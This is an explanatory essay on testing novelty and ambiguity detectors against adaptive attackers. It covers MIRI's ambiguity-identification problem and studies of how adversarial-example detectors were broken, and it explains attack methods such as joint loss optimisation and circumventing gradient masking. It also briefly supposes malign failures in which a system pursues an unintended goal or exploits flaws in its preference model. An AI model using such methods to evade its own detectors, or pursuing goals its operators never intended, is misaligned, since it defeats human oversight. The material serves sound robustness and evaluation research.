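# Worst-case evaluation of novelty and ambiguity detection

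## What is ambiguity identification, and how does an adversary change it?

Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of building a machine-learning system that can tell when its training data do not settle how to treat a new input, and that then asks a human or gives no answer instead of guessing. Most tests of this ability draw inputs at random from some collection and report the system's average performance. A worst-case evaluation uses inputs that someone has searched for because the system fails to flag them. The same system can do very well on the first kind of test and very badly on the second, largely because rare failures barely change an average but a search can find them.

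The term "ambiguity identification" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, raised the problem as part of value learning, in which a machine tries to infer from examples what its operators want. They imagined a training set that labels many observations of happy humans as good and many observations of suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits might be that people value human-shaped things mimicking happy emotions, and a system that learned this rule might start building animatronics. Because the intended rule fits the training set too, they asked how a system could find the dimensions that its training data don't cover and query its operators about them.

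In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put the problem first on a list of eight and restated it for ordinary classifiers. The classifier should detect cases that the training data leave under-determined, and query the user "only when necessary". Without that last condition, a system could avoid all mistakes by asking about everything, but it would be useless. Any training set fails to cover an enormous number of dimensions, most of which nobody cares about. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, operators care whether the human-shaped things are human, and much less whether there is a breeze.

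### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old story in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network works so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that every Soviet tank in the photographs was in sunshine and every American tank was under cloud, so the network has only learned to measure brightness. A better classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification.

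The story is probably false. The 1992 article by Dreyfus and Dreyfus that Taylor and colleagues cite for it does not mention Soviet tanks. *Detecting Tanks* (jefftk, 2015) quotes the passage, which describes a network meant to distinguish woods with tanks from woods without and calls the story a "legend". In other versions, the weather is reversed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (Gwern) collects the variants and tentatively traces them to a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Gwern would prefer that people use real cases of biased data. Taylor and colleagues also report one such case, which they heard from Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory sorted bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy because the laboratory had prepared each type on a different day and the bubbles in the slides differed in size.

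An input is ambiguous when two rules that both fit the training data give different answers on it. In the tank parable, the rules "Soviet tanks" and "bright pictures" both fit every training photograph, but they give different answers on a bright photograph of an American tank.

The definition needs to limit the rules to some set of plausible ones. Otherwise every new input is ambiguous, since for any data one can write a rule that agrees with all of it and gives the opposite answer on the next case. Which ambiguities a system can detect therefore depends on that set. A Bayesian classifier, which spreads probability over many possible settings of its parameters, would automatically become uncertain about the bright American tank if one of its variables tracked how much light levels matter. Taylor and colleagues wrote that "the trick is having the right variables", and they thought this quite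 difficult in practice. They also wrote that ordinary neural networks do not identify ambiguities by default and tend towards overconfidence.

What the system asks about also matters. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to classify images by brightness and then asks the user about pixel fields of intermediate brightness. The baffled user marks them "not tanks", and the classifier infers that only very sunny pictures show tanks, so its questions have refined the wrong boundary. It would be more useful to ask first whether more than one plausible concept could describe the boundary.

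A commenter on the same page was less worried, arguing that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two competing classifications, so the hard part would be getting the system to want to ask. A reply objected that a system still learning by induction who its user is and what that user wants cannot rely on that knowledge while acquiring it. The commenter's point seems stronger for a system that already has a good model of people than for a tank classifier, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to learning that model.

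### Four things that are easy to confuse

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, gives the example of a classifier that has learned "cat" from pictures of house cats and dogs. A lynx is ambiguous for this classifier because "house cat" and "any cat" both fit the training data but label a lynx differently.

If no training picture contains the sea, a picture of a house cat on a fishing boat is novel, meaning unlike the training data. But both rules classify it as a cat, so stopping to ask a person for the label would waste their time. The rules can also disagree about an input that doesn't look novel. A bright picture of an American tank contains nothing strange, because the training data includes that tank and that much light, though never together. A detector that looks for strange pictures may well fail to flag it.

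An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to cause a model to make a mistake. The talk uses the best-known one, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Their classifier correctly labelled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence, but labelled it as a gibbon with 99% confidence after they added a tiny perturbation.

The panda example also shows that low confidence is different from ambiguity. The classifier had low confidence on the original picture, which it labelled correctly, and very high confidence on the doctored one, which it got wrong. A rule that triggered a request for help below 90% confidence would have flagged only the original. Low confidence can even be the correct response to an unambiguous input. If human labellers split evenly over a blurred photograph, every plausible rule may predict 50%, and one more label would settle nothing. The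 talk illustrates ambiguity with four models that all fit the same eight training points but classify a new point differently from one another. The new point is ambiguous because the models disagree, and one model's confidence may not reveal that disagreement.

### How people score a detector

A detector is any mechanism, inside the main model or alongside it, that flags an input as novel, ambiguous or hostile. It typically computes a score, and the system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a flag on an ordinary input, and a miss is an input that should have been flagged but wasn't. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which reduces coverage, the share of ordinary inputs on which the system does not abstain. If 5% of ordinary inputs trigger false alarms, coverage is 95%. A miss does no harm if the system answers correctly by luck, but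 it may instead lead to a confident mistake, which is a wrong answer given without abstaining.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector scores a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

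AUROC assumes that the novel and familiar inputs are both drawn at random, so it can mislead when an attacker chooses the novel ones. Suppose a detector scores 999 of every 1,000 novel inputs above every familiar input, and the remaining one below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.999, but this falls to 0 if an attacker submits only inputs of the second kind.

### When someone disguises the tanks

Taylor and colleagues extend the tank example to what happens after the classifier is deployed. The Soviets learn that it is in use and start disguising their tanks, imperfectly, to look like American ones. The inputs now depend on the classifier, so guarantees that assume training and test data come from the same distribution no longer hold, much as when spammers rewrite their messages in response to a spam filter.

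Suppose paint and hull shape always matched in the training photographs. "Judge by the paint" and "judge by the hull" then fit the training data equally well, and they give different answers for a Soviet hull in American paint. By the definition above, this disguised tank is another ambiguous input, but it arises differently from a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. The change in weather is natural shift, a change in inputs that nobody chose in order to make the system fail. Someone painted the tank after looking for a dimension that the classifier had neglected, which makes it adversarial shift. The disguise must be imperfect, because a perfect one would leave nothing in the photograph to tell the two tanks apart, and it would be unfair to blame a detector that sees only the photograph.

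Something similar has since happened with aircraft. In 2023 satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane covered this way. The Defense Post (2024), covering the same remarks, reports that she gave this as the likely aim. Her remarks are decent evidence that the tyres are meant to confuse such models, but they don't show that the tyres work.

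Moore proposed letting soldiers label the new pictures themselves and retrain the model, which amounts to answering the classifier's query. She also noted that if retraining takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. The answer to a query usually stays useful under natural shift, but an adversary can make it obsolete.

The US standards institute NIST separates deliberate from natural shifts in its taxonomy of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) includes altered images that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. This is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but a deployed detector's inputs carry no such label, so it has to handle both natural changes, such as a cloudy day, and deliberate ones, such as paint.

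This distinction is easy to confuse with another, due to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which sorts failures by what the system does once it fails. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly. In a malign failure, it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano explicitly counts poor behaviour that serves an outside attacker as benign. The painted tank that goes undetected is therefore a benign failure under adversarial shift, while the animatronics builder would be a malign failure that can occur without an adversary.

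Christiano admits that the line can blur, and his example applies directly to ambiguity. Suppose a system predicts what a human prefers, then searches over all strategies for the one that scores best on that prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search tends to find the places where it is wrong. The system's own optimiser then has the same effect as an attacker, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs gives little reassurance even when nobody is hostile.

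*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a related measure, error-incoherence, which is the fraction of a model's error that variance causes. Variance is the part of the error that is inconsistent from one outcome to another, and the rest is squared bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This split does not reliably separate malign errors from benign ones. If the tank classifier calls the same painted tank American every time, its error has no variance, but the network is not competently pursuing anything.

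### From the average case to the worst case

A detector that misses 1 novel input in 1,000 has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of missing at least one of 100 novel inputs that arrive at random. Many users could accept that. But an attacker who tries 10,000 novel inputs, chosen no better than at random, can expect about ten misses, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 22,000. To reduce the attacker's chance of success to 10%, the detector's miss rate would have to fall to about 1 in 95,000.

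This attacker learns nothing from his failures, but one who can see the detector's scores can move step by step towards inputs that score lower. The miss rate then matters little compared with whether a miss exists among the inputs he may use, and how long it takes to reach one. Nobody can check a worst-case claim such as "robust to attack" without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what he may change and what resources he has.

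Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes random tests and attacks with the same formula. It treats a red team, the people who try to make a system fail, as a process D that produces inputs x. M is the model, and C checks whether the model's output is catastrophic. P_D(C(M(x))) is then the probability that an input from D leads to catastrophe. A red team that usually finds nothing may still have a small chance of success. In this formula, a random test and an attack differ only in D, and a low probability of catastrophe under one D does not guarantee a low probability under another.

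How much worst-case performance matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where the priority is avoiding the worst failures. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argued against relying on more capable systems to close the gap between average and worst-case performance without special effort. Systems that were superhuman in a narrow domain had turned out to be highly vulnerable to attack, and worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind.

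### Zero significant mistakes

Taylor and colleagues therefore want guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They concede that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning, but argue that in safety-critical systems one small mistake can have catastrophic consequences. The guarantee is more lenient than it sounds, because the system may ask many questions while it learns and may still make minor errors afterward.

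Christiano proposes a weaker standard. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and would focus on malign ones, though he grants that benign failures can be very dangerous when the stakes are high. That exception covers most of the worrying failures of a classifier that aims weapons, so the stricter standard of eliminating benign failures too seems right there, although it is unclear whether any method can meet it.

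Calibration does not meet the worst-case standard. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Taylor and colleagues consider, outputs a set of plausible labels for each input, and the set contains the true label about, say, 95% of the time. A set containing both "Soviet" and "American" flags the input as ambiguous. But at 95% coverage, the true label can fall outside the set on about 50 of every 1,000 inputs, and even a single error could be highly undesirable. The 95% is also an average over all inputs, so the errors can be concentrated in one kind of input. If disguised tanks make up 5% of the inputs, the method could be wrong about every one of them and still achieve 95% coverage.

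The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the order in which examples arrive carries no information. This assumption fails if the tanks' paint changes once the classifier is in the field. Raising 95% to 99.9% would reduce the number of errors, but the guarantee would still depend on exchangeability. Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning as a precedent for the stronger kind of guarantee. A KWIK learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times and, under certain conditions, makes no critical errors.

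## How is a detector tested against an attacker who knows how it works?

For most detectors built in practice, nobody can prove a guarantee like the one KWIK learning offers, so researchers test them with attacks instead. A detector may survive because it is good or because the attack was weak, and readers can't tell which from a table of results.

Most of what researchers know about telling these apart comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures, such as the photo of a panda that a classifier labeled a gibbon. The change is too small to alter what the picture shows, so everyone agrees on the right answer and failures are easy to count.

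### Ten detectors and three attackers

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. Theory gives some reason to doubt that detection is easier than correct labelling, although it sounds easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. They used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

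They considered three attackers, who differ in what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and simply attacks the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters.

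The limited-knowledge attacker trains a second detector in the same way as the real one and creates images that fool it. These images often fool the real detector too, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool it and the classifier with the same picture. If he dealt with them one after the other, he could easily undo his first success while securing the second, since a change that hides the picture from the detector may also restore its correct label. Carlini and Wagner therefore put both aims into one quantity and minimised it. For one of the detectors, this was

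‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)).

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one, so the first term keeps the two close together. The term ℓ stays high until the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. ℓ₂ stays above zero until the detector scores x′ as at least as ordinary as half of the training pictures. The number c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The attack then uses gradient descent. It calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the total, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

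The most obvious kind of detector is a second neural network trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. One of these caught 98% of the zero-knowledge attacker's digits. The perfect-knowledge attacker fooled it every time with only slightly larger changes (a mean distance from the original of 2.31, compared with 2.05 when there was no detector). An attacker with limited knowledge did almost as well against a very similar detector. He trained his own version on half of the data and fooled the defender's version, trained on the other half, 98% of the time.

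Another detector relied on a large statistical difference between ordinary and altered MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the images' borders, which are blank in ordinary digits but carry faint marks after typical attacks. The difference was an accident of the dataset and disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid creating it by leaving the borders unchanged.

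The detector most relevant to ambiguity, of the ten, runs the network 30 times on each picture, switching off random parts each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. These versions of the network are a bit like the rival rules in the tank parable. This detector was also the hardest to beat. It caught 95% of the zero-knowledge attacker's pictures on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with perfect knowledge.

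They then found that the attack had failed because the values in their formula varied so widely in size that gradient descent couldn't make progress. So they took several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for a picture that all of them mislabeled in the same way. This worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

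Disagreement between models can therefore be a good warning on inputs that arrive by chance but work poorly against an attacker, who can search for inputs on which the models agree and are wrong. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a detector that withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge most of the time.

They also suggest reporting at least the share of attacks a detector catches when 1% of ordinary inputs trigger false alarms, which corresponds to 99% coverage. Accuracy alone means little, because a detector that is right 60% of the time might never raise a false alarm or might flag nearly everything. One of the ten detectors caught 99% of simple attacks. When tested on a stronger attack that made no attempt to evade it, the detector caught 81% but also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

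### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses what he knows about the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts, and a new one has to be designed for the changed version.

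Athalye and colleagues would tell the attacker at least the model's architecture and how the defender trained it, and would allow queries to the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, start from full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector that it adds to every output does not, because the attacker can subtract the expected output from the actual one and recover the vector.

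In 2019, Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing a detector only against a zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner had included this attacker in their 2017 work just to show that some detectors failed even against it. Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making this explicit, and ask people to stop citing the 2017 work to justify testing only against such an attacker.

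Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This seems right for an attacker who has his own copy of the model. A limit on queries can still be realistic when the attacker can reach a deployed system only from outside, provided the threat model states the limit.

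### Scoring the worst case for each input

An evaluator can combine the results of several attacks in two ways. One is to calculate the system's score against each attack and report the lowest. The other, which Athalye and colleagues recommend, is to take the most damaging attack for each input and then average over the inputs. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the system survives attack a on input x, and 0 otherwise, where a system that may abstain survives by giving the right answer or no answer. The recommended score is the mean over x of the minimum over a of f(a(x)), instead of the minimum over a of the mean over x.

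An invented example with five inputs and three attacks shows the difference:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mistake | survives | survives | mistake |
| 2 | survives | mistake | survives | mistake |
| 3 | survives | survives | mistake | mistake |
| 4 | mistake | survives | survives | mistake |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
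| **Share survived** | **60%** | **80%** | **80%** | **20%** |

The strongest single attack is A, which lowers the system's score to 60%. But an attacker who has all three can use A on inputs 1 and 4, B on input 2 and C on input 3, and the system then gets only one of the five inputs right. The score under the strongest attack for each input can never be higher than the score under the strongest single attack, because the last column includes every mistake that the single attack causes.

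The gap in the table is larger than usual. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the worst case for each input. They still prefer the stricter per-input score, partly because it prevents confusing comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

### When the attack gets lost

An attack that uses gradient descent has to calculate which way to change each pixel. If a defence spoils that calculation, the attack will fail and the defence will look robust, even though every image that could fool it still exists. This is called gradient masking. It can happen because the defence contains an abrupt step, such as rounding, because it adds randomness, or because it repeats a calculation so many times that the gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. Defenders often cause it without meaning to.

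Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partially, mainly by better estimating how to change the input. Where a defence contained an abrupt step, they ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the change. Where a defence was random, they averaged over many random draws.

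One defence randomly resized each picture and added padding around it. Its designers had considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues built an attack that averaged over samples of those choices, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

A malfunctioning attack often produces results that make no sense. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so if he does worse, something is wrong with his attack. Something is also wrong if random guessing finds a damaging picture that gradient descent missed, if one large step works better than many small ones, or if allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't help. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for all of these, and doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.

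Another check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change a picture. The attack should then succeed every time, since it can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on a plain grey picture. A system that abstains could correctly flag the grey picture, but the attack could instead turn a picture of a dog into an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the detector should let through. Labelling that photograph "cat" would be no real mistake, but the check only tests whether the attack can produce it.

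For defences that abstain, Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve showing how performance on ordinary inputs suffers as the rejection threshold changes. They call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not satisfy all of them.

### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried

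This advice changed how designers tested their defences. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from major conferences to cover a variety of ideas. They got around all thirteen, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Most of the defences added no robustness.

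Designers commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence, without asking how to change it for their own. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that was a poor measure of its success, so running it for longer would not have helped.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones that had failed. An effective attack on many detectors was to choose an ordinary picture of another class and alter the input until the network's internal activations matched those for that picture. A detector that uses those activations then has little evidence that the input was altered.

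It probably matters who attacks the detector. People who have spent months on a defence have an incentive to stop when their attack fails. When Carlini and Wagner's attacks failed, they went back to find out why. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to break their own work. They also estimated that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

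### Testing the attack

An honest attempt at an adaptive attack can be weak, so it would help to measure its strength. One approach is to require the detector to withstand many attacks at once. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) runs a collection of attacks on each picture, with four different quantities for the attacks to optimise, and discards the altered pictures that don't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for a picture only if it catches every altered version that remains.

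A detector can raise far more false alarms when it must catch several attacked versions of each picture, made by optimising different quantities, than when it faces only one. Granese and colleagues tested LID, a detector that uses the distances between an input and its neighbours, against one family of attacks on CIFAR-10. They set its threshold to catch 95% of the attacks and then measured false alarms. When the attacks optimised only one quantity, LID flagged between 50% and 84% of ordinary pictures, depending on the quantity. When it had to catch all the versions of each picture, it flagged 95% of ordinary pictures, so coverage was only about 5%.

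A detector sometimes scores higher against all the attacks than against only some of them, even though the test against all of them is supposed to be harsher. Feature squeezing, another detector, had an AUROC of 0.735 against attacks that optimised one quantity and 0.754 against all the attacks. Granese and colleagues attribute this to discarding the attacks that fail to fool the classifier.

Suppose an attack fools the classifier on four pictures out of ten, and the detector catches two of the four. Its detection rate is 50%. Now add a second attack that fools the classifier only on the other six pictures, and suppose the detector catches all six. The detection rate rises to 80%, even though the attacker has only gained options. The number of confident mistakes, where the classifier is fooled and the detector misses it, is two out of ten in both cases. Adding an attack can never lower this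 number, so it seems the better measure for a worst-case test.

MEAD has a more serious limitation, which Granese and colleagues acknowledge, in that its attackers don't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner call these zero-knowledge attackers. MEAD can therefore show that a detector is weak, but not how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack itself. They modify the defended system so that it is certain to have a weakness, then check whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, the attack's failure against the original system is no reason to believe that system has no weakness.

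For each test picture, the evaluators create many slightly altered copies, some well within the threat model's limit on changes and others exactly at it. They keep all of the network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the copies at the limit in a different class from the others. Each copy at the limit is now a permitted alteration that changes the label. They run the original attack on this modified system, and the attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of the pictures. They also try a purely random search, because the attack's success is weak evidence of its strength if random guessing succeeds too.

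Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector lets through the copies at the limit, so there is always a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector. But the detector's designers tuned it for a different classifier, and it may rarely reject anything in this new setting. An attack that ignored the detector could then pass this version.

The inverted version closes this gap by choosing copies at the limit that the detector flags. The attack now has to find a picture that changes the label and also sets off the detector. An attack that doesn't account for the detector will struggle with at least one of the two versions, so Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to pass both.

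Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to thirteen published defences, three of which used detectors, and the original attacks failed the tests for eleven. For one detector that nobody had yet broken, the original attack scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted one. That attack targeted only the classifier, so they wrote one that targeted both the classifier and the detector. The new attack scored 99%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 99% to below 12%. For another unbroken defence, which had no detector, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. That led them to a bug in the evaluation code. After they fixed it and lengthened the attack, accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

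An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as two did. In one, the attack itself worked, but the researchers had used it wrongly, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy to find. Failing the test doesn't invalidate an attack's successes either. Four of the later attacks that had broken these defences also failed it, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. A confident mistake is enough to show that an attack succeeded, so the test matters when an attack produces none.

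### Can anyone automate this?

This takes a lot of expert work, so a program that did it would be very useful. But Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence is that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences, and that each attack needed tuning to its target.

In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which automates part of this testing with a fixed collection of varied attacks that need no tuning by hand. Croce and colleagues also created RobustBench, a standard benchmark for comparing robust classifiers. Granese and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no equivalent for detectors.

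AutoAttack's record supports both sides. Zimmermann and colleagues report that unmodified attacks from the collection broke two of the thirteen defences they examined. With one of these defences, the classifier's accuracy was 32% under the designers' own attack and 8% under an attack from AutoAttack. But the attacks that broke the two defences still failed the test with a planted weakness, and Zimmermann and colleagues think they were probably not the best attacks to use against those defences.

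An AI agent that reads about a defence and writes a new attack for it doesn't have to follow any single strategy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such agents. The agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to produce adversarial examples that get past it. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Another broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations.

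The exercises are also versions of defences from the research literature, so much of the difficulty probably came from messy code. Both agents date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents found attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that any new defence should at least have to survive attacks by such agents. That seems a sensible use for them. It would also change current practice, since the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most work on safeguards for language-model agents used no adaptive attacks.

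Tramèr and colleagues still seem right about fixed attacks. Their argument is much weaker for agents that can work out why an attack failed and try something else, and experiments can measure how well agents do this. Even then, a successful automated attack is more conclusive than a failed one. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated benchmark for the defences of AI agents, claims only a "pragmatic assessment" and leaves it to attackers with full knowledge to show whether a defence can be broken in principle.

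*APEX* (2026), which proposes one such defence, shows how hard it is to interpret a failed attack. The paper reports trying AutoDojo in one setting, where it barely improved on the original attacks. The reported stress tests leave out that setting because it added so little pressure, and the paper warns that the result might be specific to that combination of attack and model. The small improvement could mean that the target was hard to break or that the automated attack was weak. One way to learn which would be to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it.

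## What do novelty and ambiguity benchmarks measure, and what happens when an attacker picks the inputs?

Most benchmarks for novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, don't include an attacker. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, mix unseen pictures from that dataset with pictures from another, and measure how well a detector tells the two apart. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random novel picture as more novel than a random familiar one.

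### One dataset as familiar, another as novel

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised this design for image classifiers and compared nearly 40 methods. In one version, a classifier learns the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 from 50,000 photographs. The detector then scores 9,000 new photographs of the same ten kinds, along with pictures from six other datasets. Two of these datasets count as "near" because they also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The other four, which contain digits, textures and scenes, count as "far" and are usually easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues removed over 2,000 pictures whose content overlapped with the familiar classes.

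No method did best on every dataset. All of them did poorly on a harder version of the test, in which the familiar pictures include some whose appearance has changed. For example, if dogs are a familiar class, the detector should still accept a blurry photograph of a dog as familiar.

Besides AUROC, Zhang and colleagues report FPR@95. They treat novel pictures as the positive cases, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar pictures that trigger false alarms when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the share of novel pictures that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The two numbers can differ a lot, and the second is more useful for estimating confident mistakes.

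In this design, "novel" means that the picture belongs to none of the classes the classifier knows. If someone shows a CIFAR-10 classifier a mountain, every label it can give is wrong, so flagging the picture is always right. A pickup truck is more ambiguous. CIFAR-100, one of the "near" datasets, has a class for pickup trucks, while the trucks in CIFAR-10 are all big ones. "Big truck" and "any truck" both fit the training data but disagree about a pickup. Asking a person would be sensible here, but the benchmark can't distinguish this case from the mountain.

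Zhang and colleagues took difficulty into account for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, by sorting the novel datasets into near and far according to how badly existing detectors did on them. But this selects whole datasets that were hard for earlier detectors, and a new detector may fail on different pictures.

### Novelty for agents

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a fault in its controls can change all its later inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) accounts for this by adding observation faults to a recording of a clean run, but introducing action and physics faults while the agent is running. The benchmark tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulated landing task.

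Several detectors performed well on corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responds to actions remained difficult. Mittag and colleagues compare scores after the onset of a fault with clean scores from the same moments of the flight, so a detector gets no credit for scores that rise during every landing.

The anomalies come from a preset list, and one of the eight detectors illustrates why that matters. It keeps a running total called a cumulative sum,

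g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k),

where e_t is some measured error at step t, ν is its usual average and k is a small allowance for noise. Small excesses add up, so the method works well against a sustained fault. But if an attacker keeps the error at or below ν + k at every step, a total that starts at zero stays there, however long he continues. Whether he can crash the craft within that allowance is a separate question, and an average over preset faults doesn't answer it.

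### Do the scores measure novelty?

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors don't measure what these benchmarks are supposed to test. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't have to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. It may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

Two kinds of detector are common. Uncertainty-based detectors flag an input when the classifier is unsure which label to give it. Feature-based detectors flag an input when its features, the network's internal description of it, lie far from those of the training pictures. Neither test is equivalent to checking whether the input comes from a different distribution.

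Uncertainty can be high on familiar pictures and low on novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's uncertainty is rightly high. When Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors on these photographs and a set of novel ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the classifier's uncertainty was about the same on them as on familiar pictures, and the detectors did little better than guessing. Across 14 classifiers, uncertainty-based detectors missed over 60% of novel pictures on average at 95% coverage.

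To show how feature-based detection fails, Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs as the novel class. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A standard detector that measures distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

Li and colleagues also tested how much using the features better could help. They trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and novel pictures, information a real detector doesn't have. The oracle's errors still exceeded 5%, even for the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data. They call these errors irreducible, which seems a bit strong because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might do better.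 But the best real detector was consistently worse than this limited oracle.

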